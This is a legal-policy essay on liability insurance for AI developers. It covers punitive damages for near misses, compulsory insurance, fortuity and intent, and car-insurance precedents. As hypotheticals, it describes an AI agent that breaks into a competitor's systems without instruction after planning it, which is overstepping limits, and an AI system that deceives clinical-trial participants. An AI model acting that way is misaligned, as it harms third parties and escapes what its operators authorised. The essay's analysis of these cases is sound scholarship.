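Abraham and Sharkey estimate in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* that liability insurance pays as much as 80–85% of all tort damages. If a state bars insurance for the punitive damages Weil proposes, the developer has to pay them from its own assets, and any amount beyond those assets adds no deterrence.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a $2 billion award. The expected cost is $20 million a year. If the developer has only $500 million and no insurance, it can lose at most that amount, so its expected cost is about $5 million a year. It is judgment-proof for the other $1.5 billion. Now suppose a precaution would halve the chance of an award. The table leaves out compensatory damages and the insurer's own costs.

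| Developer | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $2 billion itself | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Has $500 million, no insurance | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Fully insured, premium follows the risk | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Fully insured, fixed premium | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

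If the precaution costs $4 million a year, it is worth taking, but the uninsured developer with $500 million will not take it. Insurance solves this only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. For a developer that can easily pay $2 billion, the bar on insuring punitive damages does not weaken incentives and may strengthen them.

Allowing insurance would not make the smaller developer buy enough of it. The company has only $500 million to lose, so it has little reason to pay $20 million a year to insure against an award that it mostly could not pay anyway. It would buy full cover only if required to, and Weil also proposes compulsory insurance.

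Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommended punitive damages for catastrophic risks and evidently expected insurers to pay some of the awards. They thought that insurers would have to adapt, "potentially underwriting" liabilities from near misses, though insurers can do that only where the law allows it. Three of the seven authors worked for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or an affiliated research lab.

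### Would the bars apply?

Judge Wisdom's reasons in *McNulty* for barring insurance of punitive damages do not fit Weil's damages well. He exempted damages for simple negligence, and a strictly liable developer may not have been careless. His objection that insurance lets wrongdoers escape punishment does not apply if the award isn't a punishment. His concern about deterrence does apply, since Weil's damages exist to deter. But compensatory damages also deter, and Wisdom did not object to insurers paying those.

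The main danger for Weil's proposal is the label "punitive damages", because a court with a settled rule against insuring them may apply it to anything a legislature calls by that name. The better reading is that such rules assume culpable conduct. California's bar, for example, developed around awards that require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. However, no court has had to decide whether such a rule covers damages like Weil's, and an insurer facing a $2 billion claim would have good reason to argue that it does.

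Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would help the insurer argue against coverage. Money paid into a fund looks more like a fine, and barring insurance for it would not leave a victim unpaid.

The policy's wording might also defeat the claim, even in a state that allows insurance for punitive damages. Liability policies typically cover damages for bodily injury. Weil's damages would qualify under the Arkansas Supreme Court's reasoning, since a developer owes them only if somebody was hurt. But nearly all of the $2 billion is for injuries that never happened, and an insurer could fairly say it never agreed to cover those.

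Florida and some other states make an exception for vicariously assessed awards, allowing insurance to cover them. A developer there might argue that its liability is vicarious because the AI system deceived the trial participants. This argument probably fails under current law. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and Weil, Pistillo and colleagues note that no court has held a software system liable for one. The award would therefore be for the developer's own decision to train or deploy the system.

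If the plaintiffs proved recklessness, the award would be ordinary punitive damages, and the usual state rules on insuring them would apply. In California, a reckless developer would have to pay the award without insurance, while a careful developer might be able to insure against the same near miss. This would be sensible, but it would depend on a clear finding about recklessness.

### Insuring damages that correct incentives

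Economists have long defended punitive damages that do not depend on bad behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If four victims suffer equal harm and only one sues, a company that pays that victim four times the harm pays for the total harm. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, would award them for this reason even where the defendant's conduct was not egregious. Weil applies the same idea to a company that would escape liability for a catastrophe because it could never pay the damages.

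On this view, punitive damages replace compensatory damages that the courts would otherwise fail to collect. Insurers can pay compensatory damages, so there is no obvious reason to stop them from paying these punitive damages too.

Baker similarly concludes that the less intent the law requires for punitive damages, the weaker the case against insuring them. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose already knows the rule, so only the cost will stop him, and insurance removes much of that cost. Someone who breaks it by accident is more likely to improve when an award reminds him what the rule requires, which can happen even if he is insured.

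He also sees a use for punitive damages under strict liability, a combination that some scholars consider contradictory. Under a negligence rule, companies may meet the legal standard even if they expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause, but under strict liability they take less care if they expect to pay for less than all of it. If that is right, the unpaid $1.5 billion in the earlier example is a particular problem for Weil, who wants strict liability.

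The reply to Baker's argument is moral hazard. The argument works best for inadvertent mistakes, but a company deciding whether to deploy an AI system has time to calculate, like the truck owner with failing brakes in Justice Hecht's example. If its premium stays the same whatever it does, insurance removes its financial reason to wait. Baker relies on insurers to control moral hazard, but they can do that much more easily with drivers, who have accident records and convictions, than with new AI systems.

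A large deductible would meet much of this objection. If the developer with $500 million had to pay the first $500 million of any award and an insurer paid the rest, the developer would have as much of its own money at stake as it would if insurance were barred. It would also pay a premium to cover the remaining $1.5 billion, and that premium might fall if it took more care. Even if the insurer priced the risk badly, the developer would have no less reason to take precautions than it would without insurance.

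A legislature that adopted Weil's damages could also expressly authorise insurance for them, as Virginia did for punitive damages for negligence. A court in another state might still apply its own public policy to the contract, so a federal statute would be more reliable.

### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) agrees with Weil about the problem but would rather have the government charge developers for the risk in advance. He first objects that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil largely concedes this. He told AXRP that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are "much more prestigious people than I am", and would probably not follow him either. He has more hope for legislation, though he admits legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

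Trout's second objection is that the punitive damages may violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In the clinical-trial example, they are 200 times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Porter puts the Court's suggested maximum at 4 to 1, though he notes that state courts have upheld 16 to 1.

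Weil answers that some precedents support high multiples, and that a statute might give developers the fair notice that due process requires. Even with notice, the ratio looks reasonable only if a court compares the award with the harm the developer risked. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, which would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

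A state might do better to declare that the damages are not punishment. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, finds that the Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a purpose of punitive damages and increasingly emphasises retribution, but that states keep some freedom to set their own goals. The declaration would also help against a public-policy bar on insurance. However, the Supreme Court might not accept it, and many judges will see $20 million for a $100,000 injury as punishment.

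Trout also doubts that courts will find harms that are reliably connected with catastrophic risk. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely. The plan does not need many, since developers will take care if they expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a near miss before it caused a catastrophe. Weil also worries that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The elasticities in his formula should limit this by making awards largest for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they are among the hardest numbers to estimate.

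Trout's remaining objection is that courts' estimates would be improvised and would vary widely, so developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil suggests estimating N from tests of the AI system. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of causing one that way, and the chance that it would if it could. The sum of the expected harm is a minimum, because the evaluators will not have thought of every way the system could cause a catastrophe.

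Weil also points out that any policy on AI risk requires estimating that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This advantage is limited because, by his own account, N is the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or deployed the system. The jury therefore must not raise N merely because an accident followed. It can use the failure only as evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

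Weil's main answer is that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average. That is true only for a company that can pay any award. Suppose the right figure is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion. A developer with $2 billion would pay $1 billion on average, half of what it should. Full insurance would correct this, but investors and insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Reti and Weil assume that buyers of AI catastrophe bonds would want 10–14% a year for bearing an expected loss of 2%. At that rate, insuring against a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion award would cost $200–280 million a year if the price were proportional to the amount covered, or $100–140 million if it were proportional to the expected loss.

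## Mandatory insurance for AI developers and harm done on purpose

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes mandatory insurance because a developer with $500 million has little reason to insure itself against a $2 billion award. The paper presents this as an alternative to the private safety auditors that some legislators favour. Developers would choose and pay those auditors, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has a reason to be more careful, because it pays for the mistake itself if it underestimates a risk.

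The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, while insurers would assess the AI systems. Weil's earlier proposal tied the minimum to a model's dangerous capabilities. In the essay, the minimum varies with circumstances, and the premium depends on factors such as training compute, safety tests and how widely the developer deploys the model. Developers whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay more. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would make the insurer reassess the policy.

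Weil limits the requirement to harms that private capital can pay for. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could cover an AI disaster of that size. The insurer would be judgment-proof too, so its premium would not reflect the risk. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He leaves the most extreme risks to other tools, including a government backstop, near-miss punitive damages, and a rule making every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe.

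Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows more directly from nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The cap need not make developers careless, because a company's assets already limit what it can lose. If the cap is well above those assets and insurance is compulsory, more money is at stake than under unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

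Trout proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers. Developers would pay it a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Experts would earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly would then do best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee.

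The government could not pay for human extinction either, so for risks of that kind the fee is in effect a tax. That may be an advantage here, because a developer that pays before anyone is hurt has an incentive to reduce the risk without a court having to decide whether an insurer may pay.

As of December 2026, no American law or pending bill appears to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, and Weil says linking it to insurance would take an amendment. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

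Washington has paid more attention to liability than to mandatory insurance. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Eastland (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law. Neither approach helps much if the developer cannot pay damages.

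### What the premium leaves out

An insurer bases its premium only on what it might have to pay. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the developer owes $10 million in compensatory damages and $2 billion in punitive damages. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year. If the law or the policy keeps the insurer from paying punitive damages, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year, while the developer's total expected liability is $20.1 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the premium by about $50,000.

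Weil answers that mostly the same precautions prevent small and large harms. Better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both the claims that insurers do pay and the risk of catastrophe. This is plausible for those precautions, but it assumes that developers will not find cheaper ways to prevent only the small incidents. Weil himself has raised a similar worry about near-miss damages.

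Weil mentions two federal programmes as models for covering larger losses, and both treat punitive damages separately. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all operators contribute, whichever reactor failed. In 2005 Congress set the maximum contribution at $95.8 million per reactor, rising with inflation. The U.S. Code (2018) bars courts from awarding punitive damages for a nuclear incident against anyone the federal government has agreed to indemnify for it.

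This ban is narrower than it looks. It covers only incidents since August 20, 1988, so a court refused to apply it to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to a summary by ELR, an environmental law publisher, the court also noted that Congress had declined to abolish punitive damages in nuclear cases. Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 suggested that companies with reactor licences could still owe punitive damages for wilful or reckless misconduct. The ban seems meant mainly to keep taxpayers from paying punitive damages.

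Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government shares insurers' losses from large attacks. Section 107, as printed in the U.S. Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*, says that punitive damages "shall not count as insured losses". An insurer may still cover them where state law allows, but the government will not share the cost.

If Congress indemnified AI developers and copied the nuclear ban, courts could no longer award punitive damages against them for any near miss that the indemnity covered. That would remove Weil's main tool for the risks that insurers cannot price. It would weaken Trout's proposal less, because his fees are meant to serve the same purpose. Under the terrorism rule, courts could still award punitive damages, and developers, or any private insurers willing to cover them, would pay.

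### Whose intent counts?

The fortuity requirement also limits an insurance mandate, because liability insurance covers only harm that is accidental from the insured's standpoint. Applying this requirement to AI depends mostly on analogies with older cases about drivers and employees.

Suppose a user gets a model to help attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for weak safeguards. The developer's policy should cover the claim because the developer did not intend the harm, although the user's own liability policy would not pay. Terrorism insurance likewise covers deliberate harm by someone other than the policyholder.

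The larger doubt is whether the developer owes the hospital anything. Eastland quotes a researcher who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility. The developer should not lose coverage merely because it expected some misuse, though insurers might argue otherwise. A trucking company expects some crashes and is still covered for them. The developer's claim to coverage would be weaker if it knew that this user was planning an attack and kept serving him.

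Read literally, the exclusive liability Trout proposes would also free the malicious user from paying his victims. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act avoids this by preserving the liability of anyone who knowingly takes part in an attack, and an AI statute would need a similar exception.

An AI agent that a business uses to find suppliers might break into a competitor's systems without being told to. The agent is not a policyholder, so its "intent" should not matter, even if its records contain a detailed plan. If neither the developer nor the business expected the break-in, it was an accident from their standpoint, and both policies should cover the resulting liability unless they exclude AI.

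Trout notes that some scholars would treat the developer like the agent's employer. The developer could still be covered, because some courts let a company insure against an assault that an employee committed without its knowledge. An insurer might reply that a system running a whole department is more like a manager, whose misconduct counts as the company's own in states like Kansas. That argument seems weak as long as no court treats software as capable of committing a tort. Evidence of earlier incidents would threaten coverage more. If tests had shown that the agent often broke into other companies' systems, the insurer could argue that the developer expected the next break-in.

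The third case is a developer that releases a model knowing that serious harm is nearly certain. Its policy probably would not pay, because the developer itself had that knowledge. Section 533 would bar cover in California, and Massachusetts has a similar rule. In *Sheehan v. Goriansky*, the state's highest court said that ordinary insurance against liability for a wilful wrong is void, but that insurance may still cover conduct that is "merely wanton or reckless".

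"Nearly certain" is hard to define for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because such a product is nearly certain to hurt somebody. If that were enough to rule out cover, no large developer would have any, so courts would have to look for knowledge of a more specific harm. They would also have to decide whose knowledge counts, since a safety researcher may have warned that the model would cause deaths while the chief executive believed the safeguards would work.

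The researcher's warning would be the insurer's best evidence for refusing to pay, which gives developers a reason not to put such warnings in writing. Weil's scheme might help because insurers would ask for risk assessments before selling a policy. An insurer that had read the warning and charged for the risk would have a weak case for refusing to pay. In California the insurer might still win, because the parties cannot waive Section 533 by contract.

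An ordinary mandate would therefore leave victims with only the developer's own assets when the developer had behaved worst.

### How compulsory car insurance dealt with this

In April 1935 a motor vehicle inspector named Arthur Wheeler stopped Leo O'Connell for driving a truck dangerously in Somerville, Massachusetts. Wheeler stood on the running board, showed his badge and asked for O'Connell's licence. O'Connell drove on, Wheeler took the key out, and O'Connell swerved sharply, throwing Wheeler off and severely injuring his hand. The trial judge awarded Wheeler $640 and found that O'Connell's conduct was "wilful, wanton and reckless" rather than negligent.

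The truck's insurer argued that the state's compulsory insurance covered only negligence and that public policy forbade insuring a wilful wrong. The state's highest court rejected both arguments in *Wheeler v. O'Connell* (1937). Ordinary insurance protects the policyholder, but the legislature had made this insurance compulsory to compensate people hurt on the roads, who need the money just as much if the driver meant to hurt them. The court held that the statute's public policy replaced the usual rule, and that even an express exclusion for wilful conduct would have been illegal.

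The judge in *Wheeler* did not find that O'Connell set out to injure anyone, so it is not quite a case of deliberate harm. North Carolina's supreme court went further in 1964, in a case where a man had deliberately driven across a sidewalk and into his victim. It held that the injury counted as an accident for compulsory insurance because it was one from the victim's point of view. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Knight*, a North Carolina appeals court applied the rule to a driver who rammed another car on purpose. The insurer had to pay only up to the legal minimum, which in 1964 was $5,000 for one injured person.

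North Carolina also let insurers write policies that required the driver to repay them for such claims. In a North Carolina Court of Appeals case (1971), an insurer seems to have recovered its money this way, and its policyholder disputed only the expenses. The North Dakota decision on punitive damages used much the same arrangement.

An AI statute could copy this, but it would have to state that the compulsory insurance applies even if the developer intended the harm. A federal statute would most reliably override rules like Section 533. The statute should also stop insurers from refusing to pay victims because the developer lied in its insurance application, as the Massachusetts law did for drivers.

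Suppose a developer with $500 million in assets and $10 billion of compulsory insurance releases a model knowing that it will cause $3 billion of harm. The results below ignore premiums and legal costs.

| Rule | Victims receive | Developer loses | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy excludes deliberate harm | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Insurer pays and cannot recover | $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
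| Insurer pays and can recover | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

Mandatory insurance that covers intentional harm creates a severe moral hazard unless the insurer can recover its payments from the developer. With that right, the developer has as much to lose as it would if the policy excluded intentional harm, but victims receive full compensation. The insurer also has a strong reason to find out what the developer plans to release.

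Other policyholders bear the cost of insuring deliberate harm. Millions of drivers can share the cost of a few deliberate crashes, and the cover for each crash has a low limit. There are only a few frontier developers, and a single bad release could use up billions of dollars of cover, so the careful companies might pay a great deal for the risk that another company behaves badly. Insurers might also refuse to sell the policy. A lower limit for deliberate harm would reduce the problem but leave more victims unpaid.

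The reasoning in *Wheeler* is based on the victim's need for compensation. It does not extend easily to punitive damages, because someone claiming near-miss damages has already been compensated.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Mandatory insurance can compensate victims without preventing any harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) judges such regulation by whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. They sometimes do, and insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But insurers have also underpriced cover to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper or hide information.

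Trout sees more room for insurers to help with AI catastrophes than with everyday product failures, because customers already punish companies for bad products. Frontier developers are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. He prefers a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers, and thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be a mistake. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because no outside money would be at stake.

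He and Weil disagree here. Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses customers. That seems right for frequent losses, but an insurer can underprice the risk of a rare catastrophe for years before anyone notices. Competing insurers also have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use.

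Nuclear power offers some support for Trout's view. Its industry safety body, which members of the utilities' mutual insurer must join, once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But the threat of government action backed that body's authority, and Trout does not think insurance can replace regulation. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which specializes in AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

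Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to the strict liability these plans rely on. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If the developer must also insure their medical costs, customers pay for overlapping cover through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless the gain in AI safety justifies the expense. This is a good argument against insuring every minor AI injury, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, where many victims may never have bought the developer's product and health insurance would not cover most of the loss.

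Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think that different uses of AI need different liability rules, and that the availability of insurance will help determine how much liability is reasonable. This dependence could become circular, because if insurers withdraw from AI, courts may hesitate to impose liability, and developers will then have even less reason to buy insurance.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Most existing business policies probably still cover AI, but that may change as they come up for renewal. Insurers cannot easily see how their customers use AI, and they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands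 of claims at once. Specialist AI policies reach only $25–50 million, and Trout's $200 billion cap is more than 600 times the roughly $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has.

A mandate would have to override these exclusions, as Congress did for terrorism. Section 105 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act cancelled existing terrorism exclusions, but an insurer could restore one if the customer agreed in writing or did not pay the extra premium. An AI mandate could not allow that, because the developers with the fewest assets to lose would be the first to give up the coverage.
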